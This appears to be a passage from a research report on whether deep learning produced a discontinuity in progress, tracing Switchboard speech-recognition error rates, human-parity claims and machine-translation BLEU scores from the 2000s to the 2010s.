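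| Further speaker adaptation | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% | 16.0% | 15.5% | 3% |

The same network's gain is 17% or 3%, depending on what it is compared with. Each technique added to the older system narrows the gap, and so does more training speech. A paper that included only the top row's comparison could have reported a gain more than twice as large as a paper that continued to the bottom row, and both figures would have been accurate.

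The network's gain was smaller with 430 hours of speech than with 50, but this may be partly because of how IBM sized the two systems. For the larger collection, IBM tripled the number of bell curves in its Gaussian-mixture system, from 50,000 to 150,000, but seems to have kept the network the same size. Google's 23% reduction with thousands of hours of speech shows that networks could keep a large advantage on big collections, at least over systems that didn't adapt to the speaker.

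### Why the gains ranged from 7% to 32%

Neural networks showed larger gains over older systems that did not adapt to the speaker than over those that did. On Switchboard, Microsoft voice search and Google voice input, the networks made 16% to 32% fewer errors than systems without adaptation that were trained on the same speech or, in Google's case, on more. On YouTube and broadcast news, where the older systems did adapt, the networks made 9% and 7% fewer errors, respectively.

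With so few tasks, this pattern could be a coincidence, and adaptation can't fully explain it. On Switchboard, Microsoft's network still made about 20% fewer errors when both systems adapted to the speaker. On TIMIT, the gap over IBM's Gaussian-mixture system was small even without adaptation, although most of the TIMIT networks lacked the context-dependent states that had helped so much in voice search. The amount of training speech doesn't explain the pattern either. The smallest gain came with 50 hours and the next smallest with 1,400, while networks trained on 24, 309 and 5,870 hours all gained more.

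The overall strength of the baseline is a better explanation, since it also covers adaptation and other techniques. In a paper on searching audio recordings, Li, Zhu and colleagues at Microsoft reported that the reduction of up to a third on Switchboard fell to a quarter when the older system used fMPE, the feature correction IBM developed for its 2004 system.

The public mostly heard about the upper end of this range. *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012), a front-page article in the *New York Times*, reported that Microsoft's new software made 30% fewer errors than the company's previous models. Richard Rashid, the head of Microsoft's research organisation, called this "the most dramatic change in accuracy" since 1979. That may well be true of Microsoft's own systems, but the 30% reduction was relative to the company's baseline, and the record error rate on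 telephone speech had already fallen by more than 20% in a single year, 2004, without deep networks.

### Company data and public records

For voice search, voice input and YouTube, nobody outside the companies can calculate how far ahead of the earlier trend the neural results came. Google's paper gives one older score for each of its two tasks, and Microsoft had published one earlier score on its voice search data, in 2009. A single earlier score isn't enough to establish a rate of improvement. Users could easily have noticed a sudden improvement in these products, but such services tend to improve in steps anyway, whenever a company releases a new version.

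Broadcast news does have a public history of results. NIST tested it for years, and IBM's test recordings came from the EARS programme, so other teams could report scores on them. But the hybrid network's 17.5% error rate was worse than the 16.0% of IBM's larger, 430-hour Gaussian-mixture system, so it could not have been a record. IBM's best result in these experiments, 15.0%, came from combining the 430-hour system with one that used features from a neural network. The combination made 6% fewer errors than the 430-hour system alone, which is about one year of progress at the pace of telephone speech recognition in the early 2000s.

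## Switchboard error rates after 2012

Switchboard is a good test for a change of slope because several labs kept reporting scores on it for a decade after the first hybrid neural result. The best published word error rate barely moved for nine years, then fell from 16.1% in 2011 to 5.1% in 2017. Whether this counts as a break depends mostly on which earlier years are used to define the trend.

*Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks* (Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2013) reported an error rate of 12.6%. IBM then took the lead with 10.4% in 2014 and 8.0% in 2015, according to Saon and colleagues. *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) reported 6.9%, which IBM later lowered to 6.6%. Microsoft passed IBM the same year. The first version of *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong,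 Droppo and colleagues, 2016) gives 5.9%, and a later version gives 5.8%. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) each reported a new record.

| Year | Lab | Error rate | Recorded speech for training | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
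| 2011 | Microsoft | 16.1% | 309 hours | Deep network in place of Gaussian mixtures |
| 2013 | Brno, Edinburgh and Johns Hopkins universities | 12.6% | 300 hours | Speaker adaptation, training on whole sequences |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | 300 hours | Convolutional network trained jointly with an ordinary one |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 1,975 hours | More speech, recurrent network, better language models |
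| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | about 2,000 hours | Deeper convolutional network, larger vocabulary |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | about 2,000 hours | Recurrent language models, more networks combined |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 1,975 hours | Deeper networks, recurrent language models |
| 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | about 2,000 hours | Language model that uses the earlier conversation |

### When neural networks overtook the older systems

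Neural networks set the published record in 2011, but they probably overtook the best older systems later. IBM's 2004 system would have had an estimated error rate of 13.0% on the same calls. The 12.6% reported in 2013 is slightly better than that rough estimate, and IBM's 10.4% in 2014 is the first neural result that is clearly better.

Results on another test also point to a later date. *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models* (Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau, 2012), from IBM, reports an error rate of 16.4% on the Fisher half of NIST's 2003 test. IBM's 2004 Gaussian-mixture system would probably have had an error rate of about 13% on the same data.

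Networks still had a large advantage over a matched baseline, however. The 2011 comparison had left out speaker adaptation, which helps Gaussian mixtures more than networks. Veselý and colleagues applied speaker adaptation and discriminative training to both kinds of system and trained them on the same 300 hours of speech. The Gaussian-mixture system had an error rate of 18.6% and the network 12.6%, a relative reduction of 32%. The researchers had used the calls behind these figures for development, but the network also made 27% fewer errors on NIST's 2001 test, which they had kept separate.

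### Extending the trend from 2004

The error rates of 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004 imply a relative reduction of about 6% a year. Continuing at that pace for 11 years gives a prediction for 2015:

$$15.2\% \times \left(\frac{15.2}{19.3}\right)^{11/4} \approx 7.9\%$$

The actual record in 2015 was 8.0%. The same calculation gives 7.0% for 2017, when IBM reached 5.5% and Microsoft 5.1%. By this estimate, neural networks had only returned the record to the earlier trend by 2015, but by 2017 the record was four or five years ahead of it.

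The close match in 2015 is partly luck, because the 15.2% comes from NIST's 2004 test and the 8.0% from the Switchboard test. IBM later ran its new systems on the old NIST tests, which allows a fairer comparison. The 2021 scores come from *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021).

| Test | IBM, 2004 | IBM, 2017 | IBM, 2021 | Reduction per year, 2004–2017 | Reduction per year, 2004–2021 |
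|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 2003 test | 16.1% | 8.3% | about 6.5% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| NIST 2004 test | 15.2% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 6.1% |

(The 6.5% is the average of 7.2% on one half of the test and 5.9% on the other.)

On the test that the 15.2% came from, IBM's 2017 system was about two years behind the old pace, which predicts 7.0%. The 2021 system was about one year ahead. Microsoft's 2017 system might have done a little better than IBM's on these calls, but not by enough to change the comparison with the old pace much. Saon and colleagues considered the old NIST tests a better guide to real progress than the Switchboard test, because nobody had used the NIST tests for more than a decade.

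Other choices of trend give very different predictions for the Switchboard test:

| Earlier progress | Reduction per year | Prediction for 2015 | Prediction for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3% (2000) to 15.2% (2004), two different tests | 5.8% | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| Cambridge, 19.3% (2000) to 16.4% (2002) | 7.8% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| 19.3% (2000) to IBM's estimated 13.0% (2004) | 9.4% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Published record, 16.4% (2002) to 16.1% (2011) | 0.2% | 16.0% | 15.9% |
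| *Actual record* | | *8.0%* | *5.1%* |

The second and third rows use the Switchboard test throughout, and the neural systems were still behind both in 2017. The third row is a demanding standard, however, because it includes the one-off gain from the Fisher calls.

### Taking the stall as the trend

The last row of the table treats the stall as the trend, and it reverses the answer. By AI Impacts' method, the 12.6% of 2013 then comes

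$$\frac{\ln(16.1/12.6)}{\ln(16.4/16.1)/9} - 2 = \frac{0.2451}{0.00205} - 2 \approx 117 \text{ years early}$$

That is enough to count as a "large" discontinuity. Measured against the average pace from 2000 to 2011, the same result is 13 years early, which makes it a moderate discontinuity. Measured against the pace from 2000 to 2004, it is two years early, which is too little to count as a discontinuity.

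One argument for using the stall is that a forecaster in 2011 who looked only at this test would have seen nine years of almost no progress. Xiong and colleagues likewise describe a "mid-2000s plateau of around 15%" that neural networks ended. But if the plateau had been perfectly flat, the formula would divide by zero, and any improvement would be infinitely early.

But the trend of 0.2% a year comes from two labs' scores nine years apart, and it leaves out the best systems built in between. If IBM's 2004 system had been tested on these calls and scored the estimated 13.0%, the 12.6% would have been almost nine years late. The 117-year figure therefore mostly reflects a missing score and is poor evidence that accuracy jumped in 2013.

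### Four years of faster progress

The case for a change of slope is much better. Between 2013 and early 2017 the record fell from 12.6% to 5.5%:

$$1 - \left(\frac{5.5}{12.6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 19\% \text{ a year}$$

With Microsoft's 5.1% as the end point, the error rate fell 20% a year. Either figure is more than three times the pace of 2000–2004. At 19% a year, an error rate halves in a little over three years, compared with almost twelve at the earlier pace. Error rates on the harder CallHome calls fell just as quickly, from 24.1% in 2013 to 10.3% in 2017, so the improvement wasn't limited to the 40 speakers the labs were competing on.

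The Gaussian-mixture systems had also improved this fast between 2003 and 2004, but they had not kept up the pace for four years, as systems did after 2013. The 2004 gains also relied on a one-off increase in training speech. IBM made a similar increase in 2015, but the systems that set record-low error rates in 2013 and 2014 used only 300 hours of speech, and those that set records in 2016 and 2017 used about as much as IBM's 2015 system.

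IBM's researchers didn't expect error rates to fall so fast. In 2015 Saon and colleagues extrapolated from historical trends and predicted that machines would match people within a decade. They put human error at about 4%, so the error rate would have to halve in ten years. That is a fall of 7% a year, close to the old pace. A year later Saon and colleagues wrote that further gains would be "considerably harder to get", and would probably take far more training data and a breakthrough in networks that map sound directly to text. By August 2017 the record error rate was about a quarter lower, without either the breakthrough or the extra data.

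The record then fell more slowly, from 5.1% in 2017 to 4.3% in 2021, or 4% a year. Over the whole period from 2004 to 2017, starting from IBM's estimated 13.0%, it fell by an average of about 7% a year. This pattern could reflect a new method that accelerated progress, or a field catching up after a decade in which few people were trying to improve this score. The data fit both explanations because nobody kept testing the best Gaussian-mixture systems to see how much they could improve.

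### What lowered the error rate

Deep learning gets the credit for the whole decline, but several of the gains came from older ideas or from parts of the system that had nothing to do with scoring sounds. The labs measured many of the changes one at a time on the Switchboard test:

| Change | Lab | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on whole sequences | Brno and others, 2013 | 14.2% | 12.6% | 11% |
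| Speaker adaptation, ordinary deep network | Microsoft, 2016 | 13.4% | 11.5% | 14% |
| Speaker adaptation, recurrent network | Microsoft, 2016 | 10.3% | 9.9% | 4% |
| Recurrent network instead of an ordinary one | Microsoft, 2016 | 11.5% | 9.9% | 14% |
| Convolutional network instead of an ordinary one | Microsoft, 2016 | 11.5% | 9.3% | 19% |
| Training speech, 300 to 2,000 hours | Microsoft, 2016 | 10.0% | 8.6% | 14% |
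| Better language models | IBM, 2015 | 9.3% | 8.0% | 14% |
| Better language models | Microsoft, 2016 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 23% |

Language models were the largest source of IBM's progress in 2015. A bigger count-based model, built from more text, lowered the error rate from 9.3% to 8.8%, though 0.1 or 0.2 points of that drop came from a more thorough search. A model that sorts words into classes brought the rate to 8.4%, and a neural language model brought it to 8.0%. On a log scale, these steps account for 57% of the improvement from IBM's 2014 rate of 10.4%. A Gaussian-mixture system could have used the same language models, so this part of the gain is weak evidence about the effect of switching to neural scoring of sounds.

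A year later, neural networks produced most of the language model gains as well. Microsoft used recurrent networks, which carry information forward from all the earlier words in a sentence instead of the last two or three. It trained some to process sentences backwards and combined the results. The new idea of 2017 was to give a model the preceding conversation, which made much less difference. In Microsoft's test, it lowered the error rate from 6.8% to 6.7%.

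Discriminative training, an old technique, helped neural networks almost as much as it had helped Gaussian-mixture systems. Its neural version, sequence training, lowered the network's error rate by 11% in the 2013 experiments, while discriminative training had lowered the Gaussian-mixture system's by 12%, from 21.2% to 18.6%. Kingsbury and colleagues found gains of 7% to 13% from sequence training on two large tasks.

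Microsoft gave each network 100 numbers summarising the speaker's voice so that it could adapt to the speaker. This helped an ordinary deep network most. It lowered the error rate of the recurrent network, which already takes in a longer stretch of speech, by only 0.4 points.

The networks seem to have made better use of extra recordings than Gaussian mixtures did. Xiong and colleagues cut the error rate by 14% with nearly seven times as much speech. IBM had also got a 14% reduction from a sixfold increase in 2004, but about half of that came through the language model. More speech didn't always help. In the comparison by Saon and colleagues, a Stanford network's error rate on the Switchboard test rose from 14.3% to 15.0% when the Fisher calls were added to its training data, although its error rate on CallHome fell.

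In the long run, better methods mattered more than extra recordings. In 2021, Tüske and colleagues at IBM reached an error rate of 5.0% with only 300 hours of speech, about as much as Microsoft's network had in 2011. That was slightly better than Microsoft had managed with 2,000 hours in 2017. On a log scale, the fall from 16.1% to 5.0% is almost nine-tenths of the fall from 16.1% to 4.3%. By 2021, IBM had also replaced the hidden Markov model with networks that map sound directly to text.

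### How many errors people make

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached "human parity". Researchers usually quoted a human error rate of 4%, which came from a private communication that Lippmann had cited in 1997, so Microsoft measured the rate again. Its staff added the test recordings to a weekly batch for the company's usual transcription contractor, without saying what they were. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the result. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on the Switchboard test and 11.3% on CallHome. The recogniser's error rate on Switchboard was 5.8%, which was not significantly different from the human rate.

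IBM disputed the claim a few months later. It hired the transcription company Appen, whose staff knew about the experiment, to transcribe the test calls. Three people worked independently, and a fourth checked their transcripts. The best of the three transcripts had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Choosing the best transcript after scoring favoured the humans slightly, but the other two were close on Switchboard, at 5.2% and 5.6%. IBM's own system had error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, so by this standard it was slightly less accurate than humans on the first test and much less accurate on the second.

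*Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) attributes much of the difference between IBM's and Microsoft's human error rates to how hard the transcribers worked. IBM's team listened to the recordings 12 to 18 times in total and could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's contractor got short, separate clips. On NIST's 2003 test, careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. Machines therefore have no single human error rate to beat, and more effort by transcribers would presumably lower the measured rate further.

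The machine's mistakes also looked much like people's. Stolcke and Droppo asked visitors at a speech conference to tell which of two flawed transcripts came from a person and which from Microsoft's recogniser. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The clearest difference was that the machine often mistook "uh", which signals that a speaker wants to keep talking, for "uh-huh", which invites the other person to continue.

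Microsoft's 5.1% error rate in August 2017 matched the rate IBM had reported for humans. That October, in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, Awni Hannun (2017), who had worked on the Deep Speech recogniser, argued that the result didn't amount to human-level recognition. He compared basing the claim on Switchboard to testing a self-driving car in one town on a sunny day without traffic. Most Switchboard speakers are native speakers of American English, and the calls have little background noise and a separate recording for each side. Recognisers did much worse than people in noise. Hannun also noted that a 5% error rate could, at worst, mean one wrong word in every 20-word sentence.

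Hannun also objected that the record systems were too slow or too expensive for most products, because they combined several networks and because some of those networks couldn't finish processing a sentence until the speaker had stopped. The record therefore measures what a lab could do with almost unlimited computing, and the accuracy users experienced may have followed a different trend.

### Where the record and the test stand

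Tüske and colleagues reported a 4.3% error rate in 2021, which was still the best published result in 2022. They described it as close to the limit of the test, which has several known flaws.

The most worrying problem with the test is that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the usual training recordings. Saon and colleagues thought this made recognisers look better than they were, since networks are good at memorising speech patterns. Stolcke and Droppo checked by separating out the four new speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had an average error rate of 7.5% on them and 5.9% on the other 36. But human transcribers, who had never heard any of the speakers, had almost the same gap, at 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four were apparently just harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to settle the matter, but the fast progress on CallHome also suggests that memorised voices weren't the main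 reason for the gains.

Some labs also tuned their systems on the test. Veselý and colleagues used it as their development set in 2013, and IBM chose some of its settings on it in 2021. This doesn't seem to have distorted the trend much. The 2013 system had an error rate of 12.6% on this test and 13.0% on the Switchboard calls in NIST's 2001 test. The 2021 system had error rates of 4.3% and 4.6%.

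Mistakes in the official transcripts matter more now that error rates are so low. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, a linguist listened to the calls again and corrected the transcripts. Most of the corrections concerned contractions, because a script had turned every "I'm" into "I am", whatever the speaker had said. The corrections alone lowered the error rate of IBM's 2021 system by 1.7 points, and those of five other recognisers by between 1.8 and 2.4 points. Further changes to the scoring rules brought IBM's error rate down to 2.3%. The two best of four paid human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% under the new rules, but they worked from whole recordings, while IBM's system received the speech already cut into segments.

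A perfect recogniser would therefore have scored about 1.7% on the original test. Subtracting that from every result makes the decline in the neural years even steeper, from 10.9% in 2013 to 3.4% in 2017, or 25% a year. It also makes the later slowdown milder, with a fall from 3.4% to 2.6% by 2021, or 6% a year. Progress still slowed after 2017, though, so the flawed transcripts can't be the only reason.

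Broader comparisons of recognisers, such as the Open ASR Leaderboard of 2025, now partly address Hannun's objection to relying on one test. The leaderboard's averages can't extend the Switchboard series, though, because they come from different recordings.

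## Translation scores under statistical methods, 2002–2014

Speech researchers tested their systems on the same 40 Switchboard speakers for two decades, but translation researchers mostly competed in two public contests that used new sentences each time, so the winning scores from different years don't form a trend. A few comparisons tested old and new systems on the same text, and they show that statistical translation was improving before neural networks arrived, although progress from English to German was slow in 2013–2016.

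### Two contests, new sentences each time

By 2002, NIST was running a translation contest, later called OpenMT. It mainly covered translation from Arabic and Chinese into English, and its official score was BLEU. Teams in the "constrained" track could train only on text from a fixed list, while the unconstrained track also allowed other publicly available text.

The other contest is WMT's yearly news task, which covers mostly European languages. Its organisers also ask people to rank five translations of a sentence. These rankings can't show whether one year's winner is better than the previous year's, because people compare only entries from the same year.

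BLEU scores aren't comparable from year to year either, partly because the kind of text being tested changes. In NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012), BBN's Arabic system scored 53.8 on news reports and 43.7 on web posts. The 2006 contest also included broadcast transcripts (NIST, 2006), which the 2008 contest left out.

WMT's tests vary just as much. Williams, Sennrich and colleagues (2016), in *Edinburgh’s Statistical Machine Translation Systems for WMT16*, ran the University of Edinburgh's 2015 phrase-based system on four years of English-to-German tests. It scored 20.8 on the 2013 test, 21.1 on 2014's, 22.8 on 2015's and 28.3 on 2016's. Because the system was the same each time, the 7.5-point difference between the first and last scores reflects a change in the tests rather than progress in translation.

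### How Arabic translation seemed to get worse

Constantin's 2017 review has this problem. Constantin compared the top OpenMT scores from 2008 and 2012, which were about 48 and 40 for Arabic to English and about 30 and 32 for Chinese to English, and concluded that they showed no improvement.

The 48 is Google's score of 47.7 on the main test in NIST (2008). The 40 matches the scores on a different kind of text. As NIST (2012) explains, translators had turned English reference translations back into Arabic, which gave the contest the same content in five source languages. BBN's 2012 system scored 40.9 on this text, but 49.5 on original Arabic text from 2008. So Arabic translation appears to have lost seven points or gained two, depending on which 2012 test one picks. (Google didn't enter in 2012, so its own progress isn't visible.)

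NIST had already prepared a better comparison. In 2008 it gave teams a second set of sentences, called the progress test. Teams sent in their translations and deleted all the files, so that they could translate the same sentences in later contests without having studied them. NIST published the scores of labs that came back:

| Direction | Lab | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 | Gain per year, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
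| Arabic to English | BBN | 41.9 | 43.8 | 49.5 | 1.9 |
| Arabic to English | University of Southern California | 40.3 | 43.0 | 45.5 | 1.3 |
| Chinese to English | BBN | 30.6 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 0.6 |
| Chinese to English | National Research Council Canada | 24.8 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 2.2 |

BBN's Arabic score rose by 1.9 points a year both before and after 2009. If anything, BBN improved more than the table shows, because its 2008 entries combined several systems and its 2012 entries did not.

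The 2008 scores also had to be recalculated before they could go in the same table, because NIST (2009) had changed its scoring script. The new script compared a translation's length with that of the closest of the four references instead of the shortest. IBM's best Arabic entry in 2008 scored 47.2 with NIST's old script and 45.3 with IBM's own, which already used the closest reference.

A single lab's scores can still be a poor guide to how fast the best score rose. The Canadian lab gained 2.2 points a year on Chinese, but it started far behind. The table's best Chinese score rose from 30.6 to 33.7, or 0.8 points a year.

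The Arabic record probably also rose more slowly than BBN's score. On the main 2008 test, Google's best system scored 4.5 points higher than BBN's by IBM's script, partly because Google used extra training text. If Google had led by the same margin on the progress test, it would have scored about 46.4 in 2008. BBN's 49.5 four years later would then be an improvement of only about three points, again 0.8 a year.

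### Five years of WMT winners, rated by people

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, took a different approach. They wanted to compare WMT's best systems of 2007 and 2012, which had translated different sentences. To correct for the difference in difficulty, they ran one current system on both tests:

$$\text{gain} = (\text{best}_{2012} - \text{best}_{2007}) + (\text{current on 2007 test} - \text{current on 2012 test})$$

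If the current system does worse on the 2012 sentences, those sentences are presumably harder, so the difference is added to the 2012 winner's score.

Nearly a thousand online workers rated the translations on a 100-point scale, one at a time. They rated fluency by how well the text read in the target language, and adequacy by how well it expressed the meaning of a human translation. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations, with words duplicated or missing, and discarded the ratings of workers who didn't reliably mark these down, a little under half of the total.

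The average fluency rating of the winners rose from 53.5 to 58.0. The current system scored 5.9 points lower on the 2012 test than on the 2007 test, so the corrected gain is 4.5 + 5.9 = 10.4 points. After correction, adequacy rose by 10.3 points and BLEU by 13.5.

| Direction | Fluency gain | Adequacy gain | BLEU gain | BLEU change before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 22.1 | 20.6 | 24.6 | −2.7 |
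| German to English | 9.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 | +2.7 |
| French to English | 10.3 | 7.5 | 10.3 | +2.9 |
| Spanish to English | 9.2 | 7.8 | 11.3 | −1.6 |
| English to Spanish | 12.4 | 11.8 | 15.7 | +6.2 |
| English to French | 8.8 | 7.4 | 11.0 | +4.6 |
| English to German | 0.0 | 2.9 | 7.5 | +2.6 |

Without the correction, the winners' BLEU scores fell for two of the seven directions, much as OpenMT's Arabic scores seemed to.

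But most of the reported progress comes from the correction, which makes up 11.4 of the 13.5 BLEU points and 8.3 of the 10.3 adequacy points. The result therefore depends heavily on the current system, which Graham and colleagues don't name. For Czech, that system beat the 2012 winner by 2.6 BLEU points on the 2012 test, and the 2007 winner by 27.2 points on the 2007 test. One possible reason for the larger gap in 2007 is that those test sentences had been public for years, so the current system may have been trained on some of them or on very similar text. That would make the 2007 test look too easy and the five-year gain too large. The ratings support some improvement in most directions even without the correction, but ten points is probably a generous estimate.

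### From 14.6 to 23.6 in English to German

Rico Sennrich, a translation researcher then at Edinburgh, credits Graham and colleagues with a longer comparison for English to German, in which the best system of 2007 scores 14.6 and a system from 2014 scores 23.6. That gives

$$\frac{23.6 - 14.6}{2014 - 2007} \approx 1.3 \text{ BLEU points a year}$$

Both scores come from the paper and are for the 2007 test, so this comparison needs no correction for difficulty. The 23.6 is the score of the unnamed current system. The paper came out in April 2014, so that system may date from 2013, which would make the pace 1.5 points a year.

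The workers rated the two systems about the same despite the nine-point difference. On those same 2007 sentences, they gave the old system 53.7 for fluency and 58.3 for adequacy, and the current one 52.3 and 60.3. But in Czech to English, they rated the current system more than 20 points higher on both.

The 2007 winner's BLEU score may understate its quality. Graham and colleagues used the top-placed entries, which don't always have the highest BLEU scores. Sennrich's slides for *Neural Machine Translation* (2016) show a system from the 2016 contest, based on hand-written rules, that scored 23.4 in English to German. Human judges found no clear difference in quality between it and systems that scored between 29 and 31. If the 2007 winner was similarly underrated, 14.6 is too low a starting point and the estimated rise of 1.3 points a year is too fast.

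The gains were also measured on a test that gives unusually high scores. The current system scored 23.6 on the 2007 sentences and 18.7 on the 2012 ones, about a fifth less, so a gain of 1.3 points on the 2007 test would correspond to roughly one point on the 2012 test. English-to-German translation had therefore been improving by perhaps one BLEU point a year, though readers judged the improvement to be close to zero.

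### Did statistical translation reach a plateau?

Another of Sennrich's talks in 2016 had the word "plateau" in its title. The evidence is a set of scores for Edinburgh's contest systems, all on WMT's 2013 English-to-German test, which Sennrich also shows in the slides:

| System | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | 0.4 |
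| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | 0.9 |
| Better of the two | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 22.1 | 0.6 |

A syntax-based system is also statistical, but it builds a grammatical tree of the German sentence as it translates. This helps with German word order, which can put a verb far from its subject.

The phrase-based scores can fairly be called a plateau, since they rose by 1.2 points in three years, with a slight fall in the middle. The syntax-based scores rose more than twice as fast, nearly matching the estimated rate of roughly one point a year for the period before. They look flat only in the last year, and only on some tests. Between 2015 and 2016, Edinburgh's syntax-based system gained 0.1 points on the 2013 sentences, but Williams and colleagues report that it improved from 29.3 to 30.6 on the 2016 sentences. Newly added training text, consisting of news from 2015, may explain some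 of that difference.

These scores come from one lab, but its syntax-based system shared first place in the 2015 contest, so the bottom row is probably a reasonable estimate of the record among statistical systems. The language pair is a bigger limitation, because English to German had the smallest gains of the seven directions that Graham and colleagues studied. For German to English, Edinburgh's phrase-based system gained 0.6 to 1.3 points between 2015 and 2016, depending on the test.

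What a forecaster would have predicted depends heavily on the choice between "plateau" and "slower progress". Extending the phrase-based pace of 0.4 points a year from 20.3 in 2013 gives 21.5 in 2016. Extending Sennrich's figure of 1.3 points a year from the same start gives 24.2, only half a point below the 24.7 that Edinburgh's neural system reached that year. The choice of trend mattered just as much for telephone speech, but in translation the longer trend depends on an unnamed system and a winner that may have been underrated.

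### Where the statistical gains came from

More training text was one clear source of progress. In the 2008 OpenMT contest, Google entered similar systems in the constrained track, which limited training text to a permitted list, and in a track that allowed more text. With the extra text, its Arabic-to-English score rose from 45.6 to 47.7 and its Chinese-to-English score from 30.0 to 31.9. IBM also gained two points on Arabic. But BBN competed in the constrained track in all three years of the progress test, so its 7.7-point gain on Arabic must owe a lot to better methods, unless the permitted list grew a great deal.

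Larger language models also helped. The best measurements come from slightly after this period but are for the same kind of count-based model. In Edinburgh's 2016 English-to-Romanian system, removing the largest language model, whose training data included a huge collection of web pages, lowered the score from 26.8 to 25.6. Keeping the model but deleting its rarer word sequences lowered the score to 26.2.

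Better tuning let researchers add more factors to the translation score. Tuning sets each factor's weight by searching for weights that give good translations of older test sentences. The phrase-based model of 2003 had five factors. Edinburgh's systems of 2015 generally had 500 to 1,000, according to *The Edinburgh/JHU Phrase-based Machine Translation Systems for WMT 2015* (Haddow, Huck and colleagues, 2015). Edinburgh used a newer tuning method because the older one couldn't handle so many.

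By then, new factors were adding little. Haddow and colleagues grouped words into classes, which let the system learn from similar words together. This raised scores by about half a point on average across six translation directions, but did not improve English to German, where the system already used grammatical labels. New factors for word order raised the score on the 2013 English-to-German test from 20.6 to 20.8.

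The syntax-based system improved much more in 2015, and mostly because of neural networks. Williams, Sennrich and colleagues (2015), in *Edinburgh’s Syntax-Based Systems at WMT 2015*, added components one at a time and measured the score on the 2013 test after each:

| Component added | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, similar to the one from 2014 | 19.8 | – |
| Tuning for grammar as well as BLEU | 20.1 | 0.3 |
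| A different way of splitting up grammatical trees | 20.5 | 0.4 |
| Neural language model of grammatical relations | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| Grammatical information about the English sentence | 21.6 | 0.1 |
| Neural language model of word sequences | 22.0 | 0.4 |

The two neural language models account for 1.4 of the 2.2 points. They were small, with one hidden layer each, and the rest of the system was still statistical. Without them, the system would have scored about 20.6, slightly below Edinburgh's phrase-based system of the same year. Neural networks were therefore already producing most of the improvement before they replaced the rest of the system, so the case for a plateau in purely count-based methods is stronger than the syntax-based scores suggest.

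## Neural systems in the translation contests, 2014–2017

Starting in 2014, several research groups tried to replace the whole statistical translator with neural networks. On the test they used most, English-to-French translation, neural systems began well below the best phrase-based system, caught up within about a year and were clearly ahead by 2016. The English-to-German record rose unusually fast in 2016, though the rise was much smaller than a comparison with phrase-based systems alone suggests.

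### English to French

The best phrase-based system on WMT's 2014 English-to-French test was Edinburgh's entry to that year's contest, which scored 35.8 according to WMT's website. For *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le rescored its translations with the script that neural researchers were using and got 37.0, so 37.0 is the figure to compare with the neural systems' scores. Most of the papers also mention a weaker baseline, the free phrase-based program Moses, which scored 33.3 with default settings according to *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014).

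Sutskever and colleagues' own system scored 34.8, which was 2.2 points below Edinburgh but 1.5 points above Moses. This was the first time a purely neural system had clearly beaten a phrase-based baseline on a large test. The system was an ensemble of five networks, which averaged their predictions for each word. One network alone scored 30.6. The single network of Bahdanau and colleagues, from the same month, scored 28.5.

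Both systems translated less well because their vocabularies were limited. A neural translator computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary each time it produces a word, so a large vocabulary slows training. Bahdanau and colleagues' network had a vocabulary of 30,000 French words and Sutskever and colleagues' had 80,000, and both produced a placeholder for any other word. On sentences without unknown words, Bahdanau and colleagues' network scored 36.2, which was 7.7 points higher than its score on all sentences. Moses scored 35.6 on the same sentences, a gain of only 2.3 points.

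Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, trained the network to mark which English word each placeholder stood for. A separate program then looked that word up in a dictionary or, if it wasn't there, copied it. In one test sentence, for example, the dictionary can supply "écotaxe" for "ecotax", while the place name Pont-de-Buis only needs copying. This simple fix raised the score of an eight-network ensemble from 35.6 to 37.5, the first neural score above Edinburgh's.

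Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, extended the vocabulary to 500,000 words by using only a small part of it at each training step. Their ensemble, which also had eight networks, reached 37.2.

Two years later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported 41.2 and listed another system from 2016, Deep-Att, at 39.2.

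| System | Year | Networks combined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, default settings | 2014 | – | 33.3 |
| Edinburgh, phrase-based | 2014 | – | 37.0 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | 2014 | 1 | 28.5 |
| Sutskever and colleagues | 2014 | 5 | 34.8 |
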